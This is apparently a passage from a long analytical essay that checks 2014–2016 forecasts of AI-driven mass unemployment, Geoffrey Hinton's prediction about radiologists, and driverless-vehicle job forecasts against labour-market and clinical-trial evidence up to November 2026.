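Surveys of large established employers also miss hiring by companies that don't exist yet. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used US Census data to separate jobs at new firms from changes at existing ones. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million a year. Part of the difference is an accounting effect, since a firm in its first year can only add jobs. Still, someone who asked only existing firms about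 their plans in 1982 would have forecast a shrinking workforce during a long expansion, even if every answer had proved accurate. The Forum's method probably had the same bias.

Later in 2016 the consultancy Forrester forecast that by 2021 robots and "intelligent agents" (software that acts on a user's behalf) would eliminate 6 per cent of US jobs, starting with customer service. That would have been nearly 9 million jobs.

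Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, went much further in February 2016. He told a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that machines would soon outperform people at almost any task, and asked what people would do then. The *Guardian* reported this as a warning that machines could put more than half the world out of work within thirty years. The word "could" makes the claim vague, but it has a time limit of 2046.

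The two most influential popular forecasts gave no date. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued that information technology is so widely applicable that displaced workers would have no unaffected sector to move into, and that an economy with too few paid workers would also run short of customers. Ford's remedy was a basic income, which a later section covers. The YouTube video *Humans Need Not Apply* (2014), by the educational film-maker CGP Grey, compared workers with horses, whose numbers fell once engines could do their work more cheaply. It listed occupations making up 45 per cent of the US workforce and suggested that existing technology could push unemployment past the Great Depression's 25 per cent "pretty soon".

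### Employment since 2013

The basic record comes from the US household survey. The table adds the employment-population ratio (the share of people who have a job) because the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. The November 2026 figures come from *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (Money Tracker Daily, 2026), which republishes the official numbers, and *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026).

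| | 2013 | 2019 | April 2020 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 7.4% | 3.7% | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Share with a job, age 16 and over | 58.6% | 60.8% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| Share with a job, age 25 to 54 | 75.9% | 80.0% | 69.6% | 80.7% |

The employment rate among people of prime working age, in the bottom row, is higher than in 2019 and nearly 5 percentage points higher than in 2013. The share of people with a job in the middle row is 1.5 points lower than in 2019, but that row includes everyone over 65, and the large generation born after the Second World War has been retiring. Counting only people of prime working age removes most of this effect. These figures are compatible with mass unemployment only if they contain a very large offsetting error.

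The number of jobs has grown too. US payrolls were about 140 million when Sondergaard spoke in October 2014, so a third would have been about 47 million jobs. By the end of 2025, payrolls had grown by more than 15 million.

Japan and the European Union also avoided mass unemployment. Japan uses industrial robots heavily and has an even older population than the United States. Its unemployment rate fell from 4.0 per cent in 2013 to about 2.5 per cent in 2024, and the share of people aged 15 to 64 with a job rose from about 72 to 79 per cent. In the European Union, the employment rate for ages 20 to 64 rose from about 67 per cent to nearly 76 per cent over the same period. Employment in rich countries depends on many things besides technology, but a global wave of automation large enough to cause mass unemployment should have shown up in at least one of these places.

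Measuring from 2013 makes later job growth look somewhat stronger, because the United States was still recovering from the worst recession since the 1930s and employment had a lot of room to rise. The slow recovery also helps explain why the alarm spread when it did. Ford pointed to the weak job creation of the 2000s and to slow recoveries as signs that machines were already displacing people. The later rise in prime-age employment suggests that much of the weakness came from the recession, and that Ford and others mistook its effects for a long-term trend.

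### The productivity check

Employment totals can't rule out that machines took a third of jobs and everyone affected found other work. Sondergaard's forecast can be read this way, since he used the word "converted".

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a way of checking. If machines take over a share $s$ of the work and total output stays the same, output per hour rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

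If automation replaced a third of workers and total output stayed the same, output per remaining worker would rise by 50 per cent. Spread over the eleven years from 2014 to 2025, that is about 3.8 per cent a year, on top of whatever growth would have happened anyway. If the displaced workers moved to other jobs, total output would rise, so productivity should still grow quickly unless the new jobs were much less productive.

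Contrary to these forecasts, output per hour in US businesses grew slowly. It rose by about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019 and about 1.8 per cent a year between 2019 and 2024, according to official figures, both below the average of 2.1 per cent since 1947. Machines were therefore replacing labour more slowly than usual in the years when people worried most about robots.

Economists have argued, however, that measured productivity can lag behind real progress because companies adopting a new technology first spend years on training and reorganisation, which the statistics mostly fail to count as investment. Productivity growth has also been stronger recently, at about 3 per cent in 2024. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas describes a "new normal" of slow job growth in which productivity makes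 up more of the difference. This is compatible with AI having begun to raise productivity, but growth is still far below the rate that Gartner's claim would require.

### Why 2020 and 2021 are bad years to check

The pandemic hit just as the first forecasts came due. US employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020. The International Labour Organization estimated that 114 million fewer people worldwide had work in 2020 than in 2019, more than twenty times the net loss the World Economic Forum had forecast. Because of the pandemic, employment figures for 2020 alone would make the Forum's forecast look correct but much too cautious.

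Automation did not cause it. Marjory Blumenthal, a technology policy analyst who responded to Pew's canvass, had pointed out that large economic shocks, such as the oil-price rises of the 1970s, can dwarf the effects of technology.

The best available check is to look at employment before and after the pandemic. By 2019, three years into Forrester's five-year forecast, US payrolls had grown by about 6 million. They regained their pre-pandemic level in mid-2022. Employers don't usually rehire millions of people for work that robots have taken over, so the rebound is good evidence that the 2020 losses came from closures of businesses such as restaurants rather than from automation. Forrester's 6 per cent is also implausible as a count of jobs eliminated before subtracting those created elsewhere. Handel's base rate for severe job losses from all causes was only 3.8 per cent of all jobs over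 nineteen years.

The Forum's figure can't be repaired in this way, because a change of 0.27 per cent over five years is too small to separate from ordinary economic noise even without a pandemic. The executives did correctly identify routine office and sales work as a weak area. It was the part of US employment that barely grew in those years, though the jobs did not disappear.

### Autor's explanation

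The best-known reply to the alarm about job losses was *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), by the labour economist David Autor. He thought journalists and experts tended to exaggerate how far machines replace people, because they looked at the tasks a machine takes over and ignored what happens to the remaining tasks.

The argument has two steps. First, most work combines many tasks, all of which are needed for the result. When a machine does some of them faster, the others become more valuable because they now limit output. A builder who can operate an excavator gets far more done than one with a shovel, though a builder who only knows how to use a shovel is worse off, so not everyone gains. Second, because output has become cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else.

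A simple textbook model shows when the second step is enough to protect jobs in the industry being automated. Let $a$ be the hours of labour needed per unit of output, and suppose the price falls in proportion to $a$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about $\varepsilon$ per cent. Total hours of work $L$ then change according to

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \left(\frac{a_1}{a_0}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

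Suppose a machine halves the labour needed per unit, and labour is the only cost, so the price halves too. If the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is 1.5, sales nearly triple and employment rises by 41 per cent. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, employment falls by 29 per cent. Employment rises only if $\varepsilon$ is above 1. When labour is only part of the cost, prices fall less, so demand has to respond more strongly for employment to rise. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, which is why farming's share of the US workforce fell from about 41 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000. Farm workers' descendants found other jobs because households spent the savings on other things.

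Autor's favourite example was the cash machine. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of bank tellers grew slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. This complementarity protected tellers' jobs until customers moved to online banking after 2010. Banks then closed branches, and by the early 2020s the number of tellers had fallen by about a third.

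New work is harder to observe than lost work, but a lot of it appears over long periods. Esposito and Zhang cite a later study by Autor and colleagues, who estimated from eight decades of census job titles that roughly 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in titles that did not exist in 1940. Many of these titles will be new names for specialised versions of older work. Even so, listing the jobs that machines threaten, as *Humans Need Not Apply* did, omits the new jobs that appear.

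Autor's forecast has held up on employment. The United States has more jobs than in 2015, and a larger share of prime-age adults has one. But the productivity figures that count against the alarmists also make this job growth weak evidence for Autor's explanation. If machines took over little work between 2015 and 2022, then complementarity and cheaper output had little displacement to offset, and employment would have grown whether or not those effects were strong.

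Autor's argument also relied on the view, similar to Frey and Osborne's, that computers would struggle with tasks needing common sense, flexibility and judgement. Language models can now do many such tasks. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the length of task these models can complete has roughly doubled every three months since 2024. The mechanism needs some tasks to remain for people, so its past success is less reassuring the more tasks AI can do.

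### Were the forecasts early?

An employment forecast deserves the verdict "too soon" only if the job losses themselves are at least plainly under way. Machines that can do the work are not enough. Defenders of the old forecasts can now say that the forecasts were early rather than wrong, and this is reasonable to check because AI in 2026 can do much of the knowledge work that Sondergaard expected machines to take over.

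The strongest evidence for the defence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of US workers, to compare age groups within occupations more and less exposed to AI. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, even after the economists accounted for anything that affected a whole firm equally. Employment of young software developers fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak, while employment of older workers in the same kinds of jobs held steady or grew.

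The fall was concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks, with little sign of it where AI mainly assisted them. This is what one would expect if AI were doing the simple work that firms give to beginners. This finding should worry sceptics most, and it would barely show up in the prime-age ratio, which starts at age 25.

Frank and colleagues think the timing doesn't fit the claim that language models raised unemployment. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups, and compared it with the share of each group's tasks that language models could affect. Workers in the more exposed groups, such as computing, normally have a much lower risk than those in less exposed groups, such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT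 in November. After the release, the risk in the more exposed groups levelled off. If language models were the cause, one would expect it to have kept rising as more employers adopted them.

Their preferred explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve started to raise in March 2022. In a model without interest rates, exposure to AI appears to have a large effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release. Once they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, the AI terms add less than 0.001 to $R^2$, the share of variation the model explains.

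Because new graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, Frank and colleagues also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes had, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. A third dataset, of university syllabuses, also suggests that AI wasn't the cause. Graduates whose courses covered more of language models' skills found their first jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, and those who entered highly exposed occupations earned more.

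Few employers probably cut hiring in 2022 because they expected advances in AI. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans accordingly.

These results weaken the case that AI reduced employment, but they don't rule it out. The unemployment data use very broad groups and don't separate workers by age, so a fall in employment confined to beginners might not show up in the average. Interest rates were high in the same years that chatbots spread, and a single cycle of rate rises isn't enough to fully separate the two effects. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk in computing rose after ChatGPT's release. The claims data stop in October 2025, too early to show the effects of the more capable systems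 of 2026.

Other studies mostly find little effect on workers as a whole. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research that found near-universal chatbot use in workplaces that supported it but no measurable effect on earnings, and a US survey that found small wage gains and no fall in employment in exposed occupations. Using data up to the first quarter of 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and jobs created or lost at either new or existing firms.

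Esposito and Zhang also suggest why job losses might come before gains. A firm with an existing product can use AI to cut staff almost immediately, while an entrepreneur who uses it to build something new has to find customers before hiring anyone. In their model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, the dip is about a quarter of a per cent and closes after roughly seven years. They acknowledge that the flat data fit this model but would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. Both work at micro1, an AI company, and their model assumes that new products will eventually create jobs, which is much of what the alarmists dispute.

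### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers increasingly cite AI as a reason for job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the cuts that US companies announce and records the reasons they give. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's figures, puts the cuts attributed to AI at 20,992 in November 2026 and 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. That is 21 per cent of all announced cuts and 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that consumer-goods makers and insurers now also cite AI, whereas earlier it was mainly technology companies that did.

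The number of job cuts attributed to AI is still small. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023, when Challenger began to track the category. That is less than half of one per cent of the 47 million jobs in Gartner's claim. US employers normally lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people every month. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41 per cent lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, while hiring plans rose (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

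The count can be too high or too low. Some announcements are long-range plans, such as Procter & Gamble's intention to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Executives may also prefer to attribute cuts to AI when the real cause is over-hiring or poor sales, which critics call "AI washing". But the count misses companies that stop recruiting graduates without announcing it, which is the kind of change the Stanford economists found.

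### The jobs report of November 2026

The latest monthly figures superficially resemble the start of the job losses that forecasters predicted. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the government revised the previous two months down by 78,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, but Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Gould wrote in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons, as workers left the labour force.

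Berger argues that the fall of a million is probably an artefact. Each January the statistics agency adopts new population estimates but doesn't revise the earlier months, so comparisons across January mix old and new estimates. In an experimental official series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year, still much less than the growth of more than a million the year before.

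Because the number of available workers is growing slowly, fewer new jobs are also needed to keep unemployment steady. Berger estimates that a few tens of thousands a month are now enough. Payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month over the last three months, so an occasional negative month is unsurprising. Immigration policy, which has nothing to do with AI, is an important cause of the slowdown in labour supply. If machines were displacing workers on a large scale, one would expect people who want jobs to be unable to find them, but unemployment has drifted down over the past six months, and the prime-age employment ratio was unchanged in November.

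The labour market shows signs of weakness. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, described a "low hire, low fire" economy, in which workers keep their jobs but people without one struggle to get hired. Hourly pay rose 3.0 per cent over the year, while prices rose about 3.7 per cent. Such a market is hard on young people whatever its cause, so it is harder to tell how much of their trouble comes from AI.

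### Verdicts

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's 48 per cent: machines displace more jobs than they create | 2025 | Failed |
| Pew's 52 per cent: they do not | 2025 | Met |
| Gartner: one job in three converted | 2025 | Failed |
| World Economic Forum: net loss of 5.1 million jobs | 2020 | Unscorable |
| Forrester: 6 per cent of US jobs eliminated | 2021 | Failed |
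| Vardi: more than half the world out of work | 2046 | Open |
| Ford; *Humans Need Not Apply* | None | Unscorable |
| Autor: automation leaves plenty of jobs | None | Met so far |

The Pew verdicts are based on whether there would be fewer jobs, which is how most respondents seem to have understood the question. The literal question may never have an answer, because nobody can count the jobs that AI alone has created and destroyed. Treating the 48 per cent as a probability anyway gives a Brier score of $0.48^2 = 0.23$, hardly better than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

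Gartner's claim is the hardest to score as either "failed" or "too soon". It could count as "too soon" because AI can now do much of the work Sondergaard had in mind, and beginners in exposed jobs may already be losing out. But people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the US workforce, and only some of them work in exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 13 per cent fall, it would have changed total employment by well under 1 per cent, which is too little to show that the loss of one job in three is under way. If large losses do come, the forecasters of 2014 will deserve some credit for predicting the direction but little for the timing.

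Newer forecasts will be a clearer test of the defence. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The forecast remains open until May 2030, the end of the five-year period.

Some of Pew's sceptics predicted employment correctly but underestimated what AI would be able to do. Rutledge expected creativity, synthesis and problem-solving to stay beyond machines, and Michael Glassman of Ohio State University thought people would be surprised by how limited AI remained. By 2025 language models were doing a good deal of this work, so those claims are marked "too late". Mike Roberts, an internet pioneer who expected great economic pain, was much more accurate about the technology. He wrote that electronic avatars able to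 do substantial work were "years, not decades away".

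## Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton had helped develop deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks that underlies most of today's AI. His prediction is easier to check than the forecasts of mass unemployment because it covered a single occupation and had a date.

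### The statement

Hinton made the prediction in Toronto, at a conference that the data science podcast Data Skeptic names as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. MRIquestions' *Is the singularity near* quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, because it would get far more experience. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

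The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, didn't object. Gans found the argument compelling at the time but now separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton's prediction about how well machines would read images was a capability forecast in his own field. His advice to stop training radiologists implied an employment forecast, that hospitals would need few new ones. Whether to stop training them also depended on what other work they do, how many scans doctors would order and who would pay, which were outside his field.

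"Do better than radiologists" could mean spotting one disease, reading whole scans or doing the entire job. The fairest reading is that deep learning would interpret scans more accurately than radiologists do, since Hinton's reason was that machines would learn from more examples. The ten-year end of his range passed in autumn 2026.

### How well AI reads scans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI by February 2026, including 1,041 for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reprinted CNN report. Radiologists use these tools to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and help summarise reports. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that a typical tool for detecting disease checks a single type of image for a single finding, such as lung nodules on a chest scan. About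 60 per cent of models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that US radiologists read.

Hinton was right quite early about single findings. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a breast-screening system that outperformed 61 per cent of 101 radiologists. The same guidance notes that AI's advantage largely disappears when researchers compare AI with radiologists' original readings in real screening programmes.

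The largest randomised test is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read the mammogram, and about 90 per cent went to one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, with no significant increase in false alarms.

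Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds after screening had missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These results showed that screening with AI was no worse, but not that it was better.

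At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial shows that AI can do most of the second reader's work, but not that it beats radiologists by itself. The review also covers ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that tested AI alone. The AI found 98 per cent as many cancers as standard reading, within the margin the researchers had set for "no worse".

Reading a whole scan is harder, because the disease could be anything. In September 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba and a hospital in Zhejiang published a model that checks abdominal CT scans for many diseases at once. According to the abstract of *RADAR*, the model was trained on more than 400,000 examinations and doctors' reports on them, and can recognise 146 findings. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that the model outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients. The three who did better were among the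 eleven senior radiologists in the test. In practice, radiologists would also know the patient's symptoms and history.

General-purpose AI models were far behind radiologists in 2025 but have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 difficult cases involving several kinds of scan. Radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, trainees 45 per cent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 per cent. A few months later Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 57 per cent, as the same group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

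A second version in 2026 had 200 cases and scored answers partly on confidence. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758. The best models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so much of the gap in scores came from confident mistakes.

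AI met the capability forecast for some single findings, partly within the first five years. For reading scans in general, the verdict is "too soon". By autumn 2026 AI could outperform most radiologists on abdominal CT, but experts were still ahead on mixed sets of hard cases. The gap is closing fast enough that the predicted change is plainly under way.

### Radiologists' jobs since 2016

The employment forecast did much worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, collected most of the US figures below, and Mousa reported the number of training places.

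| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Caseload | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |
| Open job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 were over 60 days old |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Training places offered | 1,208 in 2025, a record |

The number of radiologists is the least informative of these measures. Training takes at least nine years after college, so nearly everyone who joined the profession in the past decade had started medical school before or around the time of Hinton's speech. The profession would have grown for years even if demand had collapsed, but vacancies would have become scarce and pay would have fallen, and neither happened. Mousa gives a slightly earlier pay figure of $520,000, 48 per cent above the 2015 average. US prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase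 was closer to 10 per cent.

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, adopted AI early. Its radiologists responded to Hinton's prediction by setting up a team to assess AI tools, and by May 2025 the clinic was using more than 250 models, mainly in radiology and cardiology. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that radiology staff at its main site in Rochester, Minnesota, had grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400. That is over five times the national growth rate, so Mayo isn't typical, but it should have been among the first hospitals to manage with fewer radiologists if AI tools made that possible.

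The implied employment forecast therefore failed. It doesn't count as "too soon", because there is no sign that radiologists' jobs have started to disappear.

### Why better image reading did not reduce employment

A program that beats radiologists on a published test will eliminate a radiologist's job at a hospital only if it works as well there as it did on the test, the hospital lets it read scans without a doctor, and it saves more time than new work takes up.

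Programs often do worse in a new hospital. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from elsewhere, because hospitals use different scanners and record data differently. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Of the models in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital. Newer models seem to lose less performance at new hospitals. RADAR's average AUC, the chance that it ranks a random scan with a disease above one without it, was 0.913 at its home hospital and about 0.895 at eight other centres, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026).

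Even an accurate program can fail to help doctors in practice. By 2010 older software was assisting with about 74 per cent of US mammograms. Researchers found that doctors at clinics that had adopted such software performed 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists working with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same images without prompts found 68 per cent. Many of those with prompts seemed to assume that an image without one was clear. MASAI is good evidence that newer AI can avoid this problem, at least in breast screening.

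Letting AI read scans alone also creates legal and financial problems. The FDA requires the makers of autonomous tools to show that their software will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, partly because one software fault could harm many patients. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would therefore save on salaries but lose income and insurance cover.

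People disagree about how much these rules matter. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace a large share of radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that AI isn't ready to do this on any meaningful scale. If Katz is even partly right, radiology is a weaker guide to occupations without legal protection, such as programming. Gans considers radiologists' survival reassuring for other workers because their job was clearly at risk, but it is less reassuring if the law kept them in work.

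Reading scans is also only part of the job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and checking which scans patients needed. The study is old, and the share is probably higher for radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans.

Finally, faster reading leads doctors to order more scans. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, and within a year radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were doing 98 per cent more CT work. After departments went digital, the median turnaround time for X-ray reports on patients discharged from emergency care fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors began to use scans more freely, and imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Mousa found no layoffs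 of radiologists as a result. Since 2016 an ageing population and wider insurance coverage have also raised demand, so AI does not account for all of the recent growth.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical department, radiologists work 100 hours, spending 36 on reading scans and 64 on other tasks. An AI tool cuts reading time per scan by a third, slightly more than the 30.7 per cent that doctors saved with RADAR's help. If the number of scans stays the same, reading takes 24 hours and total work falls by only 12 per cent, to 88 hours.

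Now suppose the number of scans rises by 25 per cent, and the other tasks grow in proportion. Let $s$ be the share of time spent reading, $r$ the cut in reading time per scan, and $v$ the new number of scans divided by the old. Total hours change by a factor of

$$\frac{H_1}{H_0} = v(1-sr) = 1.25 \times (1 - 0.36 \times \tfrac{1}{3}) = 1.10.$$

The department needs 10 per cent more hours than before. If the number of scans rose by only about 14 per cent, it would need the same hours as before. The result depends heavily on the other assumptions, as the table shows by keeping the rise in scans at 25 per cent.

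| Assumption | Hours needed (100 before) |
|---|---|
| Other tasks grow with the number of scans | 110 |
| Other tasks stay at 64 hours | 94 |
| Radiologists do nothing but read | 83 |
| AI does all the reading, and other tasks grow with scans | 80 |

The first result matches the actual growth in the number of radiologists only by coincidence. By one 2024 estimate, only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all, so AI can't have cut reading time by a third across the profession. The last row is closest to what Hinton expected. In that case, the number of scans would have to rise by 56 per cent to keep every radiologist busy, which is slightly less than the increase in imaging per patient after hospitals went digital.

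### Hinton's corrections

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he said deep learning would match radiologists in another ten or fifteen years, according to a radiology trainee's 2024 article in *The New Republic*. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected radiologists and AI to interpret scans together.

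Hinton gave a fuller account in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called the forecast "a bad prediction". He had not expected cheaper reading to lead to so many more scans. He had also based his picture of the job on a former student, a doctor who didn't much like people and had become a radiologist who only read scans. Hinton still thinks that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones. He said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists.

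The reply that Hinton got only the timing wrong is fair for his forecast of what AI could do. His 2023 revision may even prove too cautious, since AI is already close to matching radiologists and the new range doesn't begin until 2033. But the reply doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists. In 2026, Hinton said he had misjudged how many scans doctors would order and what radiologists do, and neither mistake was about timing. His employment forecast will still have been wrong if AI reads nearly every scan in 2035 but hospitals employ as many radiologists as they do now.

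Some of the replies to Hinton were more accurate. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Gans and two co-authors listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine. People still do this work, though the book left open whether radiologists would do it. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, answered that AI wouldn't replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't. AI hasn't replaced radiologists, but there is little sign that those who use it are replacing those who don't. With thousands of vacancies, hospitals have little reason to turn away a radiologist who works without AI.

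### Whether the forecast put off trainees

A widely believed forecast of job losses can cause a shortage by discouraging people from entering the occupation. The trainee who wrote in The New Republic was in college when Hinton spoke and knew "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the hype might still be discouraging medical students.

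These accounts show that the forecast affected some people, but not how many. The record number of training places doesn't show this either, because it measures how many trainees hospitals want, not how many students apply. Reincke also describes radiology as one of the most competitive specialties to enter. If applicants still outnumber places, someone else probably took the place of each student who was put off, and the forecast did little to cause the shortage. In that case, the forecast mainly hurt the students who took Hinton's advice, since those who ignored it in 2016 are now finishing their training with thousands of jobs to choose from.

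## Forecasts that driverless vehicles would replace truck and taxi drivers

The best-known forecasts about driverless vehicles came from executives whose own companies were building them, whereas Hinton was predicting what hospitals would do with other people's inventions. Most of the executives named a year. Newspapers and economists then estimated how many drivers would lose their jobs.

### The promises of 2015 and 2016

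Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune in December 2015 that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In October 2016 he told reporters that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, with nobody touching the controls.

In September 2016, John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in *Lyft Co-Founder* that fully autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides in the United States within five years. According to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016), he first expected cars on fixed routes from 2017, then cars driving below 25 miles per hour on changeable routes from 2018. He expected every Lyft ride to be autonomous within ten years, and private car ownership to all but end in large American cities by 2025. Slides that Castor presented for Lyft also forecast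 a billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025.

A month before Zimmer's essay, Ford promised a "high-volume" level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021, in a press release that Electrek (2016) reproduced. Level 4 on the industry's automation scale means that a car drives itself with no human ready to take over, but only in certain places and conditions. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that Ford's vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals.

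The claim about truckers comes from a *Los Angeles Times* headline, which Goodhall's *Beware the robo truckers* dates to 25 September 2016. TTNews reprinted the article under the same headline, *Robots Could Replace 1.7 Million American Truckers in the Next Decade*. In the text, however, analysts and executives thought only that trucks with nobody at the wheel could be on US roads within a decade, according to GovTech's reprint, *Will Robot Drivers Disrupt the Trucking Industry?* The 1.7 million was the number of truckers in the country, and nobody in the article forecast that all of them would be out of work by 2026.

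### How many drivers were at risk

In December 2016, White House economists estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs. They judged what share of jobs the vehicles might displace in each of six groups of drivers, given the drivers' other duties. They gave school-bus drivers a low share, for example, because those drivers also look after children.

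| Drivers | Jobs, May 2015 | Share at risk | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer trucks | 1,678,000 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light trucks and deliveries | 827,000 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special buses | 506,000 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed ride-hail | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
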